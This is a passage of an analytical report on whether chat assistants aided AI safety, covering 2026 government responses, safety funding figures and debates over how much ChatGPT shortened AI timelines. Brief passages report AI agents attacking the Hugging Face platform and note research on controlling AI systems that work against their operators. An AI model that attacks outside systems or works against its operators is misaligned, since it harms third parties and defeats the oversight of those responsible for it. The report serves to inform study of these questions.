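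Congress may still waste the opportunity. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so its results don't distinguish fear of dangerous AI from anger about electricity bills. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which might slow AI development a little but would not make any model safer.

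Some observers thought governments responded poorly in 2026. In late September, Parekh (2026) wrote in *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting" while the technology advanced faster than they acted. Britain's Budget and the Shenzhen agreement came later, but neither gave a regulator the power to stop a dangerous release.

### What set off the second rise

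The official documents of 2026 give different reasons from those of 2023. British officials had earlier cited ChatGPT and Bard, but in October 2026 HM Treasury wrote about cyberattacks, biological threats and job losses. The incidents happened largely while developers were testing or training models, so a company that sold no chat assistant could have caused them. They also fit Birkland's narrower idea of a focusing event much better than a popular website did. On this reading, governments would have become alarmed once AI could do visible damage, even if the public had never talked to a chatbot.

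Faster AI development also brings forward any alarm that depends on AI capability. If the investment that followed ChatGPT brought powerful AI and the 2026 incidents forward by the same amount, the incidents gave the world no extra warning, and the alarm they caused was not a benefit of chat assistants. In that case, only the 2023 alarm could count as a benefit, and its value depends on how much of the government response to it remained when the incidents began.

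A defender of the products can reply that when the incidents came, Britain still had a staffed institute with three years' experience and working relations with the main developers. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported on 13 October that the institute was already evaluating the newest models, after work with the developers and the American government. Ministers who wanted to spend more on safety could give the money to an existing body, which the Commons committee describes as having an international reputation. Under Kingdon's theory, a solution should be ready before the policy window opens, as this one was, and Peters and Hogwood found the same pattern in older agencies.

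The head start Britain got from the first wave was probably worth more than eight months of useful work, though less than the full three years. In 2023 Britain took less than eight months to go from announcing a taskforce to opening the institute, so a government that began from nothing in the summer of 2026 might have had one by the following spring. But it would have had to recruit during an emergency, competing with companies far richer than those of 2023, and its staff would have had no earlier test results to compare with their own.

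The American evidence for this second reading is weaker. By November 2026 the American institute had changed its name twice and still had no permanent director. That month, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicted that the new Congress would ask what work the institute was still doing. The White House and the Treasury led the work on the accord and the talks with China, and the institute did not produce either agreement. It may still prove useful, because the administration will need competent testers if it is to exchange testing methods with China, as Bessent expects.

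The two readings are compatible, because one explains why governments wanted to act in 2026 and the other explains what they were able to do. AI capability and incidents seem to have motivated governments almost everywhere, and in Britain the institutions of 2023 provided much of the means to act. The American case is less simple, because voters' anger about data centres and jobs is a reaction to the commercial boom, which owes a great deal to chat assistants. These products therefore helped create some of the political pressure against the industry they sped up, although much of that pressure concerns local construction and employment.

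The first wave of attention did not give the institutes legal power, and three years after Bletchley the Commons committee found that Britain still had no law on advanced AI. The committee named ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its release. It also began collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote in 2027 when it leads the G20 group of large economies. On the view most favourable to chat assistants, the attention of 2023 produced the expertise a regulator would need, but creating the regulator was left to a later scare.

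## Money for AI safety before and after ChatGPT

Private donors give far more for AI safety than they did before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy, long the largest of them, made about $46 million in AI safety grants in 2023. Now called Coefficient Giving, it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of the growth came in 2025 and 2026, and the largest donor attributes it more to how fast AI is advancing than to public alarm, so chat assistants may deserve less credit for it than their defenders would claim.

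### The yearly figures

The most useful source for the early years is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025. McAleese counted money for reducing the risks of advanced AI, including extinction, and left out work on fairness, privacy and jobs. For 2019 and 2020 he relied on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), one researcher's dataset of grants and other events, gives a figure for 2021. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the donor Coefficient Giving, gives the donor's own totals for the last three years.

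| Year | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by donors in effective altruism | McAleese |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | All spending on reducing AI risk | McAleese |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| 2022 | About $32 million | The FTX Future Fund's AI safety grants, February to August | McAleese |
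| 2023 | About $46 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants | McAleese |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, as expected in September | Coefficient Giving |

Only the last three rows share a definition. The jump from $46 million to $168 million is therefore at least partly due to a wider count that includes fieldbuilding, which covers training, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field. For 2024, the *Genealogy* puts Coefficient's technical-safety grants at about $28 million, a sixth of the figure Coefficient itself gives. Coefficient's commitments clearly doubled in 2025 and will almost triple in 2026.

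Those are commitments, and some of the money will take years to spend. Coefficient's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their operators, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Open Philanthropy's 2021 peak also included multi-year funding, with $11 million for a Berkeley research centre to spend over five years.

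It is also unclear which grants should count as safety funding. Open Philanthropy's safety total for 2017 was $43.2 million, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI for general support. If the critics are right that OpenAI made AI more dangerous by speeding up its development, most of that year's safety money added to the danger.

Other donors have grown too. Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects publicly, lists the main ones in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

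| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
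| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | About $53 million |

The rows total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it combines two public grant lists, one of which also covers catastrophic risks other than AI.

This growth exceeded the earlier trend. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 earlier grants, fitted a straight line to the donor's annual giving and predicted $105 million for 2025, in 2020 dollars. Actual commitments were well over twice that, even after adjusting for inflation. The line explained only 40% of the year-to-year variation in past giving, but a gap this wide suggests that the trend changed.

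### The collapse of FTX

ChatGPT launched 19 days after AI safety lost one of its largest donors, the FTX Future Fund. The fund had opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety projects, by McAleese's estimate, though the *Genealogy* traces only $18.7 million to named grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August.

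At that pace the fund would have given roughly $60 million in a full year, more than Open Philanthropy gave in 2023. Its disappearance makes funding in the first year after ChatGPT very hard to interpret. A defender can argue that ChatGPT attracted new money, but that the totals hide this because it only replaced the lost FTX money. A critic can answer that safety funding would have grown quickly in 2023 without ChatGPT if FTX had survived. Neither can prove their case from the totals, because FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT was released and the two events pushed funding in opposite directions.

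The record of a donor with a separate fortune is more informative. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Critch had co-founded, distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy Estonian programmer, and was the second-largest funder of AI safety in McAleese's ranking. It gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Tallinn was already worried about AI, and the fund's giving barely changed over three years of public alarm.

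The FTX fortune that paid for safety research also paid for the development of a chat assistant, long before the present boom. Bankman-Fried and some of his employees led a funding round in which Anthropic raised $580 million.

### Alarm as a reason to give

If public alarm persuaded donors, first-time donors should have appeared within a year or so of spring 2023, and some did. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023, which has since raised more than $30 million. The German technology investor Jan Beckers co-founded a foundation for technology risks the same year, and in September 2026 he committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT or the extinction-risk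 statement having prompted these people to give, but nobody has shown that either did.

AI companies also responded quickly, but with modest sums. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million safety fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. That December, OpenAI offered another $10 million for outside research connected with its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team five months later. The Forum's fund has named no new recipients in 2026 and, according to Manifund, appears to be winding down.

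Money for AI governance (research and advocacy on laws, institutions and company policy) grew faster than money for technical work. By the *Genealogy*'s count, governance funding rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million the next year, then reached $18.4 million the year after. Faster growth is what one would expect if politicians' new interest had created more to do, but the near-tripling in 2022 happened almost entirely before ChatGPT's release.

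Some funding for AI safety came before the public attention. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety in November 2022. Six months later the center organised the extinction-risk statement. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy listed the statement among the results of its early commitment to AI safety, and said that other grantees had contributed to the British summit and Biden's executive order. Open Philanthropy has an interest in claiming such successes, but the date of the grant supports its claim about the statement. At least some of the money behind the movement therefore helped produce public attention and was not a result of the popularity of chat assistants.

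Alarm probably helped indirectly by giving donors more to support. Coefficient Giving said in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that AI progress had increased both the number of qualified researchers interested in safety and the political appetite for advocacy, which had led to many promising projects. Overall, though, the alarm of 2023 is a much more plausible explanation for tens of millions of dollars a year in safety funding than for a billion.

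### Shorter timelines as a reason to give

In a September 2026 post, Coefficient's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking explained the later growth. Many experts now think transformative AI may come sooner than they once thought, perhaps within a few years, according to the post. The grantmaking head's own timeline had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI that can program on its own, "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies" and daily use of their products. The post does not mention opinion polls, open letters or summits.

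In its 2025 article, Coefficient admits it was slow to see that better AI had made technical safety research more productive, for instance by giving researchers new tools. It was catching up with the technology rather than with public opinion. This weakens the argument that a billion dollars in 2026 is a result of the shock in 2022, delayed because foundations are slow.

Safety funding that arrives because chat assistants shortened AI timelines is a doubtful benefit of those assistants. If competition brings both AI progress and the larger grants forward by six months, *d* equals *a*, as with the alarm of 2026, and researchers gain no extra time with the larger budgets. They also lose six months of work on smaller budgets.

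A defender can fairly reply that donors respond to the capabilities they notice, and a product can make them notice sooner. The writer at Coefficient cites personal use of AI, which is a small piece of evidence for Critch's view that people learn about AI by using it, and this writer can act on what they learned with hundreds of millions of dollars. If the same systems had existed only inside laboratories, a grantmaker would have had to rely on benchmark scores and rumours. So some of the increase in funding is probably due to the products. How much depends on how much sooner the products helped Coefficient understand the pace of progress, and its staff needed less help than most because they had followed AI closely for a decade.

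### Donations from AI fortunes

Chat assistants have also made some people and institutions rich enough to give on a much larger scale. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the stake was worth around $130 billion by March 2026. That made the foundation one of the world's largest charities. It plans to invest at least $1 billion in 2026. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million, including two grants for AI safety work totalling just under $2 million.

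Much of the new money is for things other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American non-profits that will share $50 million to explore how AI can help the people they serve. The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик* reports that another $250 million will go to helping workers and economies adapt to AI. The programme closest to AI safety, "AI resilience", also covers natural pandemics and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is therefore uncertain, and even that would be about 0.2% of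 the value of the foundation's stake in OpenAI.

Anthropic's founders and employees may eventually give more. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that new philanthropic assets, mostly from the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, could reach $370 billion (cited in Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give almost $40 billion a year across all causes.

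*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a scenario model to estimate how much of the same wealth would reach AI safety, given when shareholders can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose. In the central scenario, annual money for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level. About 54% of it comes from Anthropic's founders and the rest from the OpenAI Foundation. Chuzeville says this is not a forecast. The starting point looks too low, since Chuzeville assumes $0.22 billion for the whole field in 2025 and Coefficient alone committed more than that. The later figures depend on guesses about a few people. For example, if Anthropic's founders owned one more percentage point of the company, the total would rise by about $326 million a year.

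Most of this money cannot be spent yet. Coefficient's own billion comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune originated with Facebook. But the expected donations already affect what Coefficient does. Its second stated reason for expanding is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so the field should grow now to be ready for new donors later.

Safety donations from AI fortunes depend on the price of AI shares, which are valuable because investors expect AI companies to advance quickly and sell a great deal. If governments or the companies themselves slowed development, as many safety advocates want, the shares would probably fall and the donations with them. The best argument in favour of this funding is that somebody was going to get rich from chat assistants, and shareholders who worry about extinction will give more for safety than shareholders who don't. It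 is therefore better that Anthropic holds part of the market than that an indifferent rival does. But this argument is about who should own the industry once it exists, and it doesn't justify having hurried to create it.

### Whether the donors are independent

Researchers who investigate OpenAI with OpenAI's money have a conflict of interest, and those funded by the OpenAI Foundation have a less direct one. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company, and Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the foundation's AI resilience work, co-founded OpenAI. They may choose grants with complete integrity, but a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI companies would be asking for money from an institution whose wealth those limits could reduce.

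Independent funding has already proved useful. When OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, to help analyse the attack. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that such expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He also rejected the suggestion that Coefficient was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation", although Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient and it is likely to handle some of their giving.

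Some funders have written rules about conflicts of interest. Coefficient and its main backers sometimes invest in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity. Since October 2026, their stated default has been to donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. Astralis avoids the conflict by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, but this excludes it from what may become the largest source of safety funding.

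Dependence on one donor is a separate worry. Coefficient says many of its best grantees want only a minority of their income from a single source, and that policy groups in particular need backers who suit their politics and country. For example, a conservative group in Washington gains little credibility from a donor conservatives distrust. The field's funding sources are less diverse in 2026 than they appear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main round, far more than its 2025 total, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of that, and Tallinn's $34 million was about what the fund had distributed the year before. Moskovitz also contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, the new grant platform announced by Habryka, the critic of feedback training.

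### Pooled grants from governments and companies

A pooled fund can weaken the link between donors and the researchers they fund. The best example is the Alignment Project, which the British AI Security Institute created to pay for independent alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funders. In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5 million, bringing the total to more than £27 million, or about $34 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Projects, in fields from cryptography to economics and game theory, typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power and expert advice.

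OpenAI says that its contribution does not influence which projects the institute selects. This is believable because the institute already had a selection process, and OpenAI's money only lets it support more of the proposals that pass. Still, OpenAI provided more than a fifth of the fund, and the institute has some reason to stay on good terms with the company if it hopes for further contributions.

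The Alignment Project is a result of the institutions founded in 2023, because without the institute there would have been nobody in government to run it. The fund is small, worth about a fifth of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, which gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, helped to develop feedback training at OpenAI, and Coefficient, the field's biggest donor, evidently does not hold that work against him.

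Companies can also give in kind. In October 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This may help researchers who cannot otherwise afford to experiment on large models, but it is not comparable with cash because they cannot spend it on salaries.

The *Genealogy*'s conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful. The paper's largest government item includes the British taskforce's first £100 million, which was mainly for adopting AI. The paper also counts only about $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) over its whole history, about half of what Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone.

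### People to spend the money and people to do the work

Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. In May 2026 one of its team leaders, appealing for applicants, wrote that a new grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in their first year. The team leader added that when the organisation hires one fewer person, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

A well-known blogger who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He said his fund hires part-time evaluators for a month or two and grants millions of dollars on their advice, and argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't. The team leader replied that some organisations were deliberately limiting their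 dependence on Coefficient, others could use more money but not well enough to beat the alternatives, and others were waiting for someone to examine their request. The team leader also said that the slowest work was finding founders for new organisations. These are reasonable answers, but the last two describe a shortage of staff time at Coefficient, not a shortage of good uses for money.

Coefficient now makes grants faster. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and Coefficient agreed to give $10 million towards a mathematicians' institute for AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Deciding faster has drawbacks that will not be visible for years. The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 shows that a well-meant donation can help build something the donor later has to spend much more to make safe.

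For a time, the field had record sums for established organisations but less money for beginners. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and new projects, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. A new scheme that offered $1 million that summer received 581 applications and funded 33. Other programmes now support the same people, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made more than 1,200 grants.

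The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects rose from 100 to 500. Technical growth sped up around 2020, well before ChatGPT, while non-technical growth sped up around 2023, which is consistent with the public debate drawing people into policy work.

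The estimates are rough. The author estimated each organisation's size from staff pages and publications, then assumed it had been that size since it was founded, so the curve partly reflects when organisations started. Readers thought the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were far too low. One argued that the true total might be 50% higher or even double, because the author had repeatedly revised past numbers upwards.

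If the number of people working on AI safety rises by 30% in 2026, about the recent rate for non-technical work, and the money triples as Manifund expects, the money per person will more than double. Some of the extra money will go to computing power for experiments, and some will be saved for later years. Some will go to higher pay, which Coefficient encourages so that grantees can compete for talent with employers that include the AI companies, whose revenue pays for large salaries. Part of the new safety money will therefore only offset the rise in salaries that the AI boom caused.

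Training more people takes experienced supervisors. In summer 2023 MATS, a leading research programme, had 460 applicants and took about 60. It cost less than $1 million to run, so McAleese doubted that money was the obstacle and guessed that the field was short of good mentors and leaders. In the central scenario of Chuzeville's model, this shortage means the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion available in 2028, and about $20 billion accumulates unspent by 2032. Coefficient is already committing more than $0.92 billion a year, so either the model's estimate is too low or some of the current money is going out faster than the field can use it well.

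### Safety funding and AI investment

In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, more than 200 times what Open Philanthropy gave for AI safety that year. A fairer comparison includes the other safety funding McAleese found for 2023: $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about $32 million for safety teams inside four AI companies, the companies' two new grant programmes, academic research and some smaller donors. Microsoft's commitment was still about 70 times the combined total of roughly $145 million, which includes some double counting.

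The gap between safety funding and AI investment is in one respect smaller than it looks, because most of the cost of building AI is computing, and a researcher can find a serious flaw in a model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. But Microsoft was only one investor, and McAleese's total includes promises that took years to turn into grants, so in another respect the gap is larger. The Frontier Model Forum did not award the last large part of its $10 million until December 2025.

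Since 2023 philanthropic money for safety has grown perhaps twentyfold, if Manifund's expectations for 2026 are right and the definitions are close enough to compare. Safety funding has therefore risen relative to AI investment, unless that investment has grown as fast. Venture capitalists have put about another $268 million into start-ups that sell AI security, testing or tools for understanding models, mostly since 2023. The *Genealogy* counts this money separately from grants because the investors expect a return. It is still probably the clearest case of chat assistants bringing money to safety, because companies that deploy language models are natural customers for products that protect them.

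AI safety is still poorly funded compared with work on other global dangers. Coefficient estimated in 2025 that philanthropists spend about 20 times as much on climate change. That comparison implies that AI safety and security received between $450 million and $750 million in 2024, much more than most counts find. Safety's share of AI researchers may not have followed its share of funding. The number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, while a reader of the growth analysis estimated growth of 30–40% a year for researchers who make AI more capable.

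## How much feedback-trained products shortened timelines

Whether the public concern, the institutes and the money outweigh the harm of faster AI development depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of chat assistants. Guesses range from a few days to seven years. They differ because the people making them disagree about the facts and also imagine removing very different things from history.

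| Who made the guess | What would have been missing | Time gained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on feedback training and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in AI investment in a single year | Under 1 week |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A critic of Anthropic | Anthropic | 3–5 months |
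| A participant in the discussion of Critch's post | OpenAI's bets on larger models and on feedback training | 3–7 years |

All six estimates are informal guesses from online discussions, and the people who made them said so. Unlike the others, the largest is for the delay to systems like ChatGPT. The delay to powerful AI would be the same only if powerful AI arrives a fixed time after such systems.

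### From a popular product to a more capable model

A popular assistant can speed up AI development. It earns revenue and makes its owner more valuable, so the owner can raise money more easily. Rivals respond by starting their own products. The owner and its rivals then buy more computing power and hire more people, and they build more capable models sooner than they otherwise would have.

The early steps fit OpenAI's history well. The AI Now Institute (2024) exaggerates slightly in writing that the company had no business model before ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, because OpenAI had sold developers access to GPT-3 since 2020. But Altman had once told an audience, in earnest, that OpenAI's promise to its investors was to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make them money. The journalist Brian Merchant recounts that after ChatGPT, Google and Facebook rushed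 to develop products in response, while Microsoft supplied OpenAI with $10 billion in money and cloud computing. OpenAI now describes its business as a cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models attract users, and the users' money pays for more computing power.

Any step in this chain could still fail. A higher valuation does not by itself give a company more money, since an investor who buys existing shares pays their previous owner. Investors might also have funded the research without a hit product. Christiano pointed out in early 2023 that start-ups working on language models were already raising money at billion-dollar valuations, and that applications built on such models were already earning hundreds of millions of dollars. A sceptic of OpenAI's finances later argued the opposite, that investors want a return and would not invest more just because a company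 was getting close to powerful AI. If so, popular products matter a great deal.

Rivals may respond in ways that do little for research. A company that moves its best people from experiments to a rushed chatbot could even fall behind for a while. Companies also need time to turn money into staff and machines. The leading developers already had enough money in late 2022 to work at close to full speed, so extra funds could not have helped them much in the few months before GPT-4.

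Steady improvement in AI capability has so far required exponential growth in both investment and the number of researchers. Some people who study these trends expect that growth to hit bottlenecks around 2030, after which progress would slow sharply unless AI had already become transformative. If they are right, the boom may have made both the progress and the slowdown come sooner.

### The $10 billion estimate

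In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought this was far too high and asked how much total investment there was and how much it could plausibly vary.

Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of it would go to new companies, and organisations such as Google and Microsoft would spend the rest internally. He thought the total could vary by about 50% between years, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded:

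50% × 50% × $200–500 billion = $50–125 billion

His $10 billion is between 8% and 20% of that. He thought this share was reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years, and said even 40% would not seem crazy. After seeing how fast ChatGPT's audience had grown, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI in 2023, paid an average salary of $300,000, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The commenter estimated that each company had only 100,000–200,000 employees in total, and guessed that all the major companies together invested $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, which would make ChatGPT's $10 billion nearly 7% of the total. But Habryka had justified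 the $10 billion as a share of the variation, which shrinks with the total. To keep that figure, he would have to credit ChatGPT with more than a quarter of all the variation due to products.

Christiano first objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would add up to far more than the money available. OpenAI's existence, the decisions of Google's leaders, the surprising effectiveness of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the release of GPT-3 could all be credited with large effects. A later comment partly answered this objection. Independent influences sometimes cancel out, so you add their squares rather than their sizes. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 separate influences of $10 billion each could produce that variation, because 100 × 10² = 100².

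Much of the dispute then turned out to be a misunderstanding. Christiano doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, let alone investment in the company, but Habryka had meant investment in AI everywhere, most of it probably inside Google. Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%.

### From dollars to weeks

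Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He did not show the calculation, but a simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose investment grows by a factor *g* each year and ChatGPT permanently raises it by a fraction *x*. Investment then reaches every later level sooner by

ln(1 + x) / ln(g) years

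If investment doubles every year, a 2% increase equals about a week and a half of growth, and a 5% increase equals a little under four weeks. Progress also depends on things other than money. If money accounts for half of progress, the gain falls to between about five days and two weeks, close to Christiano's range. Slower growth in investment would make the gain larger.

Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the extra money would be 3 to 5 times as harmful as other AI money, because more of it would go directly to building general-purpose systems. As a rule of thumb, he had assumed that a dollar spent on AI applications shortens timelines only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed at such systems. Multiplying Christiano's figure for a single year by 3 to 5 gives at most 3–5 weeks, and multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka's estimate is higher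 because he also expected the first $10 billion to attract more money and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had enormously changed the race between companies.

Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have lengthened timelines by 1–4 weeks, allowing for effects beyond the $10 billion. His and Habryka's estimates therefore differed only by a factor of about four to eight, much less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Part of the remaining disagreement was about how history works. Christiano tends to think that fundamentals, such as the state of the technology, decide how much people invest, while Habryka gives more weight to accidents. Someone who believes in fundamentals would expect that, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a rival's product would have attracted most of the same money a few months later.

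Habryka and Christiano also agreed that the number of weeks by which timelines shortened might not capture the main harm. Habryka worried most about how many organisations would now try to build powerful AI, and he thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the laboratories then in the lead. Christiano suggested that new entrants might matter more than timelines. Altman told an audience in 2023 that he lost most sleep over the hypothetical idea that OpenAI had "done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". One reader interpreted this as a reasonable fear that smaller developers, funded because of the excitement, might stumble on a much more efficient method. More developers could make an accident more likely even if they didn't make powerful AI arrive sooner.

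### The part due to feedback training

Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited feedback training with at least half of the product's impact, so by his estimate the technique shortened timelines by 4–8 weeks or more. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, so by his figures feedback training shortened timelines by a few days at most.

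Habryka took Microsoft's Sydney chatbot as a test of this disagreement. He called it "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need feedback training to fix it. Christiano blamed careless training. He noted that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA did not, although neither had feedback training. A third commenter guessed that feedback training makes good answers only slightly better but bad answers much rarer, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by its worst behaviour. This explanation seems the most likely, since it would account for both the modest differences Christiano saw in comparisons of answers and companies' reluctance to do without feedback training.

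Feedback training could have been essential to the product and still have shortened timelines only slightly, if someone else would soon have developed it. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried this or something equally good. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. He added that no other capabilities laboratory had done the same in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

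In a footnote added much later to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano "wildly" guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI from 2017 to 2020, though not among the top ten, and that his work had sped up progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, that is about three days to a week.

A commenter on the post objected to this defence, arguing that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed feedback training anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner, and that this applies to the benefits as well as the harms. He is right that these are not the only two possibilities, but he then has to compare the size of the benefits with the size of the harms.

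### Whether an earlier product means earlier powerful AI

The estimate of 3–5 months comes from a separate argument in 2023 about whether a careful AI company does more good than harm. A critic of Anthropic guessed that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner because Anthropic existed, and that powerful AI would arrive sooner by at least as much. The critic reasoned that an early product attracts investment, talent and demand for chips, which lead to better AI, and that better AI speeds up AI research, so the head start grows.

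A person defending careful AI companies called it a big leap to assume that releasing one product three months earlier would bring other breakthroughs forward by three months. They argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back and released GPT-4 on the same date, research would have continued in the meantime, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable. They also argued that the releases and demonstrations that attract investors would all have happened before powerful AI arrived anyway.

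The two sides were relying on different models of investment. In one, ChatGPT caused so much excitement that only time limited how fast money and people could enter the field, so each month of delay in its release would have delayed AI development by a month. In the other, investment depends on how capable the best visible systems are, so ChatGPT's release date hardly matters once GPT-4 is out. The defender thought the truth was somewhere in between, because revenue depends on both, and added that image generators were also attracting investors at the time.

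OpenAI reportedly planned to launch an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT came out 15 weeks earlier. If its release brought powerful AI closer by 1–4 weeks, as Christiano thought, then between 7% and 27% of that head start carried through. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks implies that between about half and slightly more than all of it did. His upper figure is possible only if the head start grows over time or OpenAI would have waited longer than March. A few weeks is the better guess for the effect of the hurried launch alone.

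Christiano's estimate of 1–4 weeks assumes that the rest of the industry carries on, with GPT-4 and Google's products arriving more or less on schedule, so it doesn't measure how much chat assistants in general shortened timelines. If no company had sold a good assistant for several years, investors couldn't have looked forward to that revenue, and the delay would probably have been much longer than a month, though nobody in these discussions estimated it.

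### If OpenAI had not made its bets

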